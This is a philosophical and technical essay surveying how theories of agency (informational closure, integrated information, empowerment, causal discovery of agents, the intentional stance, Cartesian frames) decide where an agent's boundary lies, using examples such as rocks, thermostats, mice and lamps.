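The first system determines itself completely, and the environment determines the second. The third behaves like a lamp with a button that toggles it on and off. We can predict whether the lamp will be on next only if we know both its present state and whether someone is pressing the button, so the one bit of information about its next state belongs to the lamp and the button jointly. Bertschinger and colleagues regard such cases as a problem because neither side alone is responsible for the outcome.

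Even the lamp satisfies the idea behind pivotal control, because whether it will be on depends on the lamp as well as on what happens to the button. Unlike the lamp, people as Ismael describes them decide by drawing on memories and values, and none of these formulas measures that decision process.

### A perfect rock

The first system is awkward for a theory of agents because a bit that never changes behaves like a rock, yet it scores 1 bit on both measures of its own contribution, the maximum for a one-bit system. A stone tablet with a thousand independent marks, each either present or absent, scores 1,000 bits if the marks never wear away.

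If we assume that we already know what is written on the tablet, its score drops to 0, but so does the score of a deterministic animal whose state we know exactly. Critch's and Biehl's measures have the same problem.

Requiring the internal state to change doesn't help. A bit that flips at every step meets this requirement and has the same scores as the rock, because we can still predict its next state exactly from its present one. The same is true of a clock running in a sealed box. Requiring *closure*, meaning that the environment adds nothing to our prediction once we know the system's state, doesn't help either, because the rock is completely closed.

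Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed a stricter condition in 2006, *non-trivial informational closure*. The system has to be closed even though its next state is related to the environment, as if it carried a model of its surroundings. The corresponding measure is

$$I(S';E)-I(S';E\mid S)$$

For an independent rock, both terms are 0, so this does exclude it. But suppose we break a rock in half and treat one half as the system and the other as its environment. If the halves are the same colour but we don't know which, we can learn the colour of one from the other. With two equally likely colours, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so half a rock gets the highest possible score. Two sealed clocks started together would even satisfy all three requirements, because they change, they are closed, and each is related to the other. The formula can't distinguish a system that models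 its surroundings from one that happens to share their history.

A further problem arises if we want to find boundaries rather than compare ones we already have. Adding an independent pebble to a bacterium increases the information the system carries into its future, because the pebble's information adds to the bacterium's. Searching for the highest score would therefore keep making the system larger, so the score needs a penalty for joining independent things.

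### Cutting a system in two

*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, handles the pebble by testing what happens when we cut a system into parts. It places the border where a system's causal power over itself is greatest. In outline, we find it as follows:

1. Take a set of connected units in a particular state, and treat everything else as a fixed background.
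2. Work out how strongly the set's present state constrains its own previous and next states. We do this by setting the units to every possible state, not by watching them run.
3. Cut the set into parts, replace the signals that cross the cut with noise, and calculate how much of the constraint disappears. The cut that does the least damage gives the set's *integrated information*.
4. Compare the sets that overlap, keep the one with the most integrated information, and rule out the others.

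Suppose units $A$ and $B$ copy each other at every step, while $C$ copies $A$ and sends no signals. If we consider only next states, the present state of $A$ and $B$ fixes their next state. Replacing the signal from $A$ to $B$ with a coin toss lowers the probability of the correct next state from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the signal from $B$ to $A$ also loses 1 bit. If we include $C$, we can cut only the signals from $C$ to the other two. Since there are none, this cut loses nothing, and the larger set scores 0. The border therefore goes around $A$ and $B$. The same test would exclude a pebble, or a sensor that influences the loop but receives nothing from it.

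*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (Albantakis et al., 2014) applied an earlier version of the theory to simulated creatures that evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each creature had two sensors, two motors and four hidden units between them. Nothing inside the creature influenced its sensors, and its motors sent nothing back to the other units, so the border could enclose at most the four hidden units. The creatures' integrated information increased as they adapted to their tasks, especially when the tasks required them to remember a sequence of inputs.

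This approach avoids two problems with the earlier measures. Because we set the units' states ourselves, the two clocks no longer score higher for having started together. The theory also selects only one of several overlapping sets, whereas closure of constraints would accept both a gut bacterium and the person it lives in. But the theory's boundary around a creature excludes its sensors and motors. That may suit a theory of consciousness, but an agent without sensors and motors couldn't perceive or act.

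A high score also doesn't require a system to do anything for itself. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a sufficiently large grid of simple logic gates would have an enormous amount of integrated information, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted this and concluded that such a grid would be conscious. Even if it is conscious, the grid doesn't repair itself, pursue anything or need anything from its surroundings, so the theory doesn't explain what makes something an agent.

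### Control within the skin

In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea also look for self-determination in a system's internal structure, but without a formula. They start from the idea that something larger, which they call a *field*, guides every goal-directed thing from outside. For example, a dung beetle walks away from a dung pile in a straight line by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In experiments, beetles wearing small shields that hid the sky lost their way. The beetle's brain and muscles are necessary, but they contain no information about which way leads away from the pile.

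On Babcock and McShea's view, even a rock falling down a well has a goal in a minimal sense, because the gravitational field directs it to the bottom. The rock isn't an agent, because agency requires both the guiding field and the thing it guides to be inside the system. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. One is caught in a current and can't swim against it. The other is trying to get away from noisy children, so activity across a large part of the brain, corresponding to a wish for quiet, directs the smaller areas that control the muscles. Only the second moves as an agent. Agency generally increases with the number of levels of control inside the system and the number of such systems working side by side.

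Babcock and McShea answer determinism with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between determining an outcome and controlling it. In a deterministic world, the way someone throws a pair of dice determines how they land, but the thrower does not control the result. Babcock and McShea take $A$ to control $B$ if changes in $A$ reliably show up as changes in $B$. A person's decisions can therefore control their movements even if earlier events determined the decisions.

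This implies that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food to follow. A food gradient partly controls where the bacterium goes. Without one, only its internal structures direct its movement, although it wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. Babcock and McShea accept this, and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their environment. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure might give a different result, because a bacterium away from food changes direction largely at random, and randomness does not raise the score.

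Another consequence is that a hurricane has some agency, because its large-scale rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. Babcock and McShea exclude rocks because they have no significant internal hierarchy and control no part of themselves. But their definition of control seems too broad to exclude rocks, since it implies that the warm core of a boulder controls the layers it heats. If that doesn't count because the core is not a larger field surrounding them, then whether something is an agent depends mostly on its hierarchy, and we need a way to recognise which hierarchies qualify.

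Whether control is internal depends on where the system ends. Babcock and McShea recognise that this boundary can be hard to decide, and suggest that for many kinds of behaviour an ant may be mainly a part of its colony, with the colony as the agent. If a chemical trail left by other ants guides an ant to food, the trail's influence is external control when we draw the boundary around the ant, but internal control when we draw it around the colony.

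## Leverage and control: the boundary as the place from which outcomes are steered

Another approach starts with outcomes and traces them back to whatever steers them. In his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked how a very small cause can decide a very large event.

### Small causes and stored energy

Maxwell calls a system stable if a tiny difference in its present state makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if a tiny difference soon makes a large one. His examples of instability include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a word that starts a war. He observes that all such systems have a store of energy that nothing can release until the system reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to reach that configuration may be tiny, and in general bears "no definite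 proportion" to the energy released. Maxwell calls these configurations *singular points*. He thinks that higher beings have more of them, and that every great human achievement depends on using them when they occur.

Pressing an electric heater's switch through 2 millimetres with a force of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, takes 0.01 joules of work. A 2-kilowatt heater gives out 2,000 joules in the first second, 200,000 times as much. After an hour it has given out 7.2 million joules, 720 million times as much, with no further work by the finger. The ratio therefore depends on how long the heater stays on.

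A finger on a heater switch has *leverage*, since a small movement of the finger makes a large difference to the room's temperature. The finger also seems more responsible for the warm room than the power station that supplied the energy. But high leverage isn't enough to make something an agent, since a pebble that starts an avalanche has as much leverage as the finger, and we don't think of the pebble as an agent.

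In a chaotic system, where small differences keep growing, nearly everything has leverage over the distant future. If differences in the weather doubled every day, a disturbance a billionth of the size of a storm would be as large as the storm after 30 days. A gnat could cause such a disturbance, and so could a sun-warmed rock that heats the air above it, but neither can control whether the result is a storm or a calm day.

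### What a steersman does

In the same essay, Maxwell argues that because energy is conserved, an animal's soul can't power its body as a mainspring powers a watch. He compares the soul instead to a steersman, who regulates and directs power that comes from elsewhere.

Suppose the wind pushes a boat one degree left, one degree right or not at all, and the rudder can turn the boat by the same amounts. A rudder lashed in place keeps the boat on course in only one of the three winds. A steersman who can turn the rudder left or right but can't centre it can keep the boat on course in two, and one who can also centre it can do so in all three. *Control* requires output that varies with circumstances so that the outcome stays the same.

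Control doesn't require leverage. Someone can hold a door shut against gusts of wind by pushing exactly as hard as the wind does, which gives them control of the door but no leverage over it. But people often use leverage to gain control, because a rudder or a switch lets a small effort direct a large force.

This definition of control is too broad to pick out agents. A hot spring that keeps a rock at a steady temperature meets it, because the spring supplies more heat whenever the air grows colder and the rock's temperature hardly changes. To exclude the spring, we need to ask why its output varies.

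### Where a description stops being closed

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that agency always appears at the edge of an incomplete or approximate description, where we stop following the physical links. Compressing a gas heats it in the same way whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside. Rovelli counts both the person and the wind as agents here, because someone describing the gas takes the push as given and ignores what led to it.

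He distinguishes five notions of an agent, which differ in why we stop following the links. His example of an external agent is a meteorite hitting the Moon. The other judgements in the last column apply his definitions to rocks.

| Notion | What makes a system an agent | Could a rock qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| external | we disregard the reasons for its behaviour | yes, as the meteorite does |
| internal | it has complex internal dynamics that we could reconstruct | hardly, since little inside it directs what it does |
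| random | its dynamics are truly probabilistic | yes, if radioactive decay inside it sets something off |
| independent | its internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct | perhaps, if microscopic cracks decide which way it falls |
| supernatural | it obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws | no, and nothing else known does either |

Rovelli is most interested in independent agents, such as a person deciding whether to open a door. Until the decision, the large-scale history of the world is the same whether or not the person will open the door, and afterwards the histories differ. This is compatible with determinism because many detailed states fit the same large-scale description, and some of them lead to an open door and others to a closed one. The large-scale description works well before and after the decision but fails during it.

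The coarse-graining in the earlier example of ten coins can fail in this way. If a step turns over only the leftmost coin instead of all ten, someone who knows only the number of heads can't predict the next number, even though the arrangement of the coins determines it.

### What a choice costs

Choosing one of $N$ alternatives produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so choosing one of eight doors produces 3 bits. Rovelli argues that this information comes from an increase in entropy, which must occur because a choice is irreversible.

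He illustrates the idea with a hot system, the agent, and a colder world made up of $N$ parts. Now and then the agent comes into contact with one of the parts, chosen by the detailed motions that the description leaves out, and passes some heat to it. For a while that part is warmer than the rest, so an observer can see which of the $N$ alternatives has occurred. If the heat is $Q$ and the temperatures are $T_a$ for the agent and $T_w$ for the world, the entropy increases by

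$$\Delta S=\frac{Q}{T_w}-\frac{Q}{T_a}$$

The information in the choice must be smaller than this increase. If the temperatures are equal, the increase is zero and the agent can't choose. Rovelli finds that for a choice between two alternatives, the agent's surplus of thermal energy must be much larger than the average thermal energy of a single moving part of the world.

This limit is very loose for anything of ordinary size. Suppose the agent is at 310 kelvin, roughly human body temperature, and the world is at 300. If the agent gives off 0.01 joules of heat, as much energy as the finger used on the switch, the increase in entropy would allow about $10^{17}$ bits.

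The entropy increase also explains why choices affect the future and not the past. When one ball hits another, the laws of physics work equally well in reverse, so Rovelli thinks we call the later motion the effect only because of our perspective. A person's choice has a direction in time that doesn't depend on our perspective, because the transfer of heat can't run backwards.

A memory is a trace that the world leaves on a system, such as a footprint in mud, while an action is a trace that a system leaves on the world. Both need a past imbalance and parts that reach a common temperature slowly enough for the trace to last. Rovelli concludes that a world in complete thermal equilibrium would have no memories or agents.

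Rovelli's model shows that choice need not conflict with physics, but it doesn't help much in telling agents from rocks. A hot stone touching one pocket of cold air after another on a gusty night comes close to meeting the model's requirements. Rovelli notes that a chess computer's rules fully account for its moves, so it is only an internal agent, and its choices produce no entropy of this kind. Oddly, a friend whose values let us predict everything she does would also be only an internal agent.

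Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's notion of agency includes every interacting system and therefore adds nothing to the notion of interaction. The objection is fair against his widest sense of agency, but he also distinguishes narrower ones. They propose that an agent must also organise what it takes in from its environment and use the result in later interactions. This threshold is still low, since they allow that a single electron could in principle be an agent if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin.

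Rovelli's account does not require an agent to bring about one outcome rather than another. The hot stone affects the air, but it would not adjust if something disturbed the result.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

The philosopher James Woodward developed in detail the *interventionist* account of causation, on which $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ from outside, while holding other relevant things fixed, would change $Y$ or its probability. The pebble and the finger both count as causes on this account.

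The account also helps with a dispute about which causes count. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that when someone makes coffee, the cause is the person who decided to make it, not the person's atoms. The philosopher James DiFrisco replies that talk of an organism's decisions is only shorthand for a mechanism. An interventionist can accept part of both views. Changing the decision would change whether the coffee gets made, while most rearrangements of the atoms that left the decision unchanged would not. The decision is therefore a useful place to intervene, even if it consists of nothing but atoms.

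In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv turned the idea of influence into a number called *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensations. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\,I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over $A$. Empowerment therefore measures how much the agent could influence what it later senses, whether or not it does so.

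When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent's actions can lead to, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. A walker in a corridor who can step left, step right or stay put can reach three places, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Researchers usually treat walking into a wall as staying in place, as in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022). A walker beside a wall can therefore reach only two places, and its empowerment is 1 bit. With two steps, the walker in the open can reach five places (2.32 bits) and the walker beside the wall can reach three (1.58 bits).

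If no sensor registered the walker's position, its empowerment would be zero in both cases, however freely it moved. An agent whose actions have no effect also has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. Suppose an animal on ice can try to go left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Its empowerment over its position falls from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits. If it slipped half the time, its empowerment would be zero. If it always slipped, it would have the full bit again, because it could go left by trying to go right.

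This explains why the gnat has leverage over the weather but no control. Given the exact state of the atmosphere, each possible wingbeat would lead to different weather next month, so the gnat's empowerment could be high if it could sense the result. But someone who knows the atmosphere only roughly should give a storm the same probability whatever the gnat does, so given that rough knowledge, the gnat's empowerment is practically zero.

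In the original version of empowerment, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, which makes it a poor measure of control. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an agent then either turns it over or leaves it alone. If the agent has to decide before the toss, the final result is random whatever it decides, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. If it can look at the coin first, it can produce heads or tails as it likes, so it has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

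A more serious limitation of empowerment as a way of finding boundaries is that someone must specify the agent's actions and which features of the future count before we can calculate it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the second choice as a sensor that selects parts of the future state. If we treat the position of a loose boulder as its action and the course of the stream below as its sensation, the formula gives the boulder fairly high empowerment, even though it isn't an agent.

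### If actions had different effects

A boulder can divert a stream, but it isn't there because it diverts the stream. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish having options and influence from adapting to the consequences. Their example is Mr Jones, who can turn on a sprinkler that makes his grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't turn the sprinkler on.

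*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe doesn't qualify, even if it is exactly the right size, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

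They illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these figures, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. In either case a mouse that has had time to learn will change its choice. If we make both changes, choosing right is best again.

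Each variable in the example has a *mechanism*, a rule for how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for its reward is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. To see whether the mouse adapts, an experimenter has to change a mechanism over many trials, because the mouse can't respond to a change it has had no chance to notice. The procedure for finding agents then works as follows:

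1. Change the variables and mechanisms one at a time while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to whatever responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
2. To see what the mouse values for its own sake, cut each variable off from everything it affects and change its mechanism again. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice. It still responds to changes in the reward, because the reward affects nothing further.
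3. To see whether the mouse responds because of the consequences, cut its choice off from everything the choice affects. If choosing left or right no longer moves the mouse, it has no reason to change its rule.
4. Keep the arrows between mechanisms that pass both tests. Each one runs from a goal to a decision. Goals and decisions that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Here the procedure identifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal. It has an advantage over empowerment because nobody has to specify beforehand which variable is the decision.

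Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, with no connections to another agent's group.
- Agents always choose the best option for their goals, including after an experimenter has changed a mechanism.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order.
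- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the procedure looks for.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

No real mouse satisfies the second assumption, and nobody could carry out all the experiments the fifth requires. The fourth is close to circular because it rules out anything that adapts in the relevant way without making decisions. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still detect decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

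The result also depends on how detailed the model is. Some machine-learning systems have a "critic" that estimates the reward for each possible action and an "actor" that follows the critic's advice. If we hold the critic's advice fixed and change how actions affect the world, the actor behaves as before, because its only goal is to follow the advice. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals. In a coarser model that leaves out the exchange between them, it finds only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

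### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat controls a room's temperature, but it isn't an agent by this definition. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler on the same switch, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room got cold, making the room colder. The hot spring isn't an agent either, because it would give up heat to a colder rock regardless of what effect the heat had.

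But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it *is* an agent. They conclude the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. Once training has ended and the program is fixed, it won't adapt to new effects of its actions, but training would have produced a different program if its actions had had those effects then.

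This result is strange because the thermostat's designers may live in another country or be long dead, so no line around anything in the room encloses the whole agent. Bacteria might raise the same problem. A bacterium with reversed motors would starve if it couldn't relearn how to swim, but its lineage might adapt over many generations if natural selection favoured descendants with the opposite response. MacDermott and colleagues similarly compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur. They treat the speed of adaptation as one of several ways in which agency comes in degrees.

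The definition is therefore a stricter test than control, but whether a system passes depends on the period considered. A person adapts over an hour, but a thermostat doesn't. Over a century, a firm that makes thermostats may also adapt.

### A self as large as its reliable control

If control determines where an agent is, the self might extend as far as control does. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the self as "delimited by reliable control". The paper starts from an agent whose sensors, actuators and policy for choosing actions are all parts of the environment that can wear out or change. Losing a limb removes some of the agent's actuators, and gaining a tool or an artificial limb adds some.

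On this view, a walking stick can be part of a person while they use it, whereas an arm that has gone numb and won't move may fall outside. Suppose each command has two options. A hand that follows 99% of commands gives the person 0.92 bits of control per command, a stick that follows 95% gives 0.71, and an arm that moves at random gives none. An arm that has lost only its feeling is less clear. By the standard of empowerment, it is still under the person's control while they watch it, because they can see it move as commanded, and it falls outside only when they look away.

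We can't tell from these figures how much control is enough to make something part of an agent. A colleague who does what we ask 90% of the time gives us 0.53 bits of control per request, but most people wouldn't say the colleague is part of them. They wouldn't include the heater either, although the switch works nearly every time. People have very little direct control over their livers, so a boundary based on deliberate control would include the heater and leave out the liver. We could include the liver by counting every process the body regulates, but we would then need to know what belongs to the body.

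Christov-Moore and colleagues qualify the claim later in the paper, saying that the border between self and world depends on control and also on how well an agent can predict something and coordinate with it. Other agents can then become part of the self. They hope that artificial agents built this way would come to care for people, because protecting a person's ability to act would also protect the agent's own.

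Christov-Moore and colleagues cite experiments with simulated agents that had to keep their own internal states within limits. The agents helped a partner only when their own drive included the partner's departures from its healthy state. Observing the partner's state wasn't enough. This supports a connection between caring for others and having a stake in their condition, but it doesn't show that reliable control creates the stake. They outline a framework for further experiments and don't test the boundary itself.

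### Control by whom?

The main difficulty for all these accounts is that control seems to require a controller. Empowerment starts with given actions and sensors, and Christov-Moore and colleagues start with a policy that already has them. Kenton and colleagues find the same problem in a proposal by the AI researcher Alex Flint, who defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. His definition covers the mouse and the cheese together but doesn't determine which part is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part that can redirect the system towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any part would change the outcome, so this test doesn't narrow the choice much.

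Their procedure avoids part of the difficulty by identifying which variables are decisions. But someone must still supply the variables and a way to measure and change each one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the choice of variables. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. Identifying a decision also doesn't show where the decision-maker ends. The variable for the mouse's choice could stand for activity in its brain, the movement of its legs or the whole animal, and the experiments with ice and cheese would give the same results.

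We could try to escape the circle by starting with a small core and repeatedly adding whatever it reliably controls, but the result depends on which core we start with. If we start with the thermostat's switch, we add the heater. If we start with the brain of the person who sets the thermostat, we add the hand, the thermostat and the heater. If we start with one of two dancers who follow each other's movements closely, we may end up with both. Each result may correctly describe what that core controls, but we still have to decide which core is the agent.

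## The boundary as a feature of the description

If starting from the thermostat's switch gives one agent and starting from the person who sets it gives another, perhaps no further fact settles which is right. On this view, physics fixes everything that happens, and whoever describes it chooses where to draw the boundary. An engineer replacing a faulty thermostat draws it around the thermostat's case. Someone estimating the fuel bill does better to treat the thermostat, the boiler and the walls as one system that keeps itself at 20 degrees. The two agree about every temperature and every electric current, so no measurement could show that either has the boundary wrong.

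This implies that a boundary is good for some purpose, and that the purpose doesn't come from physics. People and bacteria can still be real, and some boundaries can still be better than others.

### Agent or device

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this idea. He distinguishes three stances for predicting a system's behavior. In the *physical stance*, we work from its materials and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume it will do what its maker built it to do. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

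*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still need Newton's laws to explain why its path is a parabola. The mechanical description of a neural network that plays Go well is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is colder than the setting" and "it tries to keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

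Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then asks how probable the outputs would be if the system were a *device*, which reacts mechanically to its inputs, and if it were an *agent*, which pursues a goal. If both were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid h)=\frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h)+M_d(h)}$$

where $h$ is the record, $M_g(h)$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d(h)$ is their probability averaged over all the mechanical rules.

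Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Described as an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, so the probability that it is an agent is about 99.9%. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favour a device by more than 200 million to one. After 100 random moves, neither description fits well, but the probability that it is a device is still 92%.

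In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows for occasional changes of goal, the odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to one. The path is the same in both calculations, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considered beforehand.

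How much an observer gains by describing something as an agent also depends on the observer's resources. Suppose the observer considers every possible program as a device and doesn't count computing time. One of those programs contains a general-purpose planner, which can take any goal and work out what to do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the planner's length to the description, however long the record is, so the intentional stance is little more than a convenience for this observer. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well, to weaken this effect.

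The calculation also assumes that someone has already identified the system's inputs and outputs. Moving the border changes which events count as outputs, so the scores for different borders would refer to different data. To compare borders fairly, we would have to score descriptions of the whole grid.

### Goals and beliefs for everything

Goals are easy to attribute. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behaviour there is some goal, in some imagined environment, for which only that behaviour is best. They construct an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything else. A rock that stays where it is would then be an ideally rational agent that believes it would fail if it moved. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best in this way, because if choosing at random among several courses of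 action is best, each of them would do just as well on its own.

McGregor and colleagues regard this result as a challenge to anyone, including Orseau and colleagues, who hopes to recognise agents from their behaviour. The triangle experiments avoid the problem because they allow only four goals. With a longer list, the observer would have to give elaborate goals less weight, since "make exactly these 25 moves" takes about as long to state as the moves themselves. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations of this kind are rarely if ever useful, but their framework doesn't yet offer a way to judge which explanations are better.

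In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), the test is consistency rather than better prediction. It asks whether a system's physical dynamics fit a reading on which the system has certain beliefs and acts optimally on them. The approach builds on Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, who deal with beliefs alone. They start with a machine, which has internal states, inputs and a rule for moving between states. An *interpretation map* assigns a belief to each state, in the form of probabilities for various hypotheses about what lies behind the inputs. In the simplest case, where the hidden cause doesn't change, the map is consistent if

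$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$. Here $\psi(h\mid y)$ is the belief in hypothesis $h$ that the map assigns to state $y$, $\psi(s\mid y)$ is how strongly a machine in that state expects the input $s$, and $\phi(s\mid h)$ is the probability of that input if $h$ is true. The equation is Bayes' rule, so each new state has to carry the belief that a perfect reasoner would have reached.

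One of their examples is a machine that keeps separate counts of two inputs, heads and tails. On one reading, its states encode beliefs about a coin whose bias could have any value. After 300 heads and 298 tails, the coin is almost certainly close to fair, and the probability of another head is about 0.502. On another reading, its states encode beliefs about whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. Only the difference between the counts then matters. The same counts, with two more heads than tails, give odds of $3^2=9$ to 1 that the coin favours heads, and the probability of another head is 0.70.

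Both readings are consistent for every sequence of tosses, so we can't determine which one is correct by examining the machine. Virgo and colleagues define a *reasoner* as a machine together with a chosen interpretation. They leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could determine which reading is correct.

Consistency rules out some interpretations. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and every input could take it from any state to any other, even with a tiny probability. Any consistent map must then assign the same belief to every state. This makes the exact version of the theory fragile, because even an excellent instrument would have the same belief in every state if a rare fault could leave it in any of them. Virgo and colleagues expect similar consistency conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, and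 those might tolerate rare faults.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals and beliefs to agency as a whole. They take the conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, split one of them in two, and argue that each of the resulting four depends on a separate choice:

| Property | What someone has to choose | Example |
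|---|---|---|
| individuality | where the border lies | Niels Bohr's person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or as something the person touches |
| source of action | which causal variables to consider | a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, which could seem to fall by itself if we leave out the ball |
| normativity | what counts as a meaningful goal | a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, which could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees |
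| adaptivity | which changes in behaviour count as adapting | a fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs but never changes |

A *reference frame* is a set of four such choices, and a system has agency only relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose between them.

The argument for individuality is the strongest of the four. If a program learns by trial and error and uses a neural network to process what it observes, we can draw its boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that moving the boundary changes important quantities, including which behaviour is best for the agent. The arguments for normativity and adaptivity seem weaker because they mostly show that "goal" and "adapt" need definitions before we can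 apply them, as most words do.

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because someone has to make it. The term "reference frame" recalls physics, where an object's velocity depends on the frame. But physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet found such rules for agency, so we can't tell how much of an agent stays the same when the frame changes.

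The best place for the boundary can also change while an agent learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the boundary between actions and observations can shift as the agent gains control and understanding. For example, a beginner driver notices the car drifting towards the kerb and turns the wheel in response. An experienced driver decides to stay in the lane, and the small corrections have become part of that action. Both drivers have the same muscles and the same kind of car, so a description that counted only muscle movements as actions would leave out what the experienced driver has learned.

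A *Cartesian frame* is a precise way of writing down one such cut. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. Suppose a lamp on a staircase has one switch downstairs and one upstairs, and is lit when exactly one of them is up. There are four possible worlds, $w_1$ to $w_4$. If the agent's options are the positions of the downstairs switch, the frame is:

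| | upstairs up | upstairs down |
|---|---|---|
| **downstairs up** | $w_1$ (dark) | $w_2$ (lit) |
| **downstairs down** | $w_3$ (lit) | $w_4$ (dark) |

We can also divide the same four worlds so that the agent's options are a lit lamp and a dark one:

| | upstairs up | upstairs down |
|---|---|---|
| **lamp lit** | $w_3$ | $w_2$ |
| **lamp dark** | $w_1$ | $w_4$ |

An agent can *ensure* an outcome if one of its options leads to that outcome whatever the environment does. In the first frame, the agent can ensure that the downstairs switch is up but not that the lamp is lit. In the second frame, the reverse is true. What an agent controls therefore depends on the frame, even when the possible worlds are the same.

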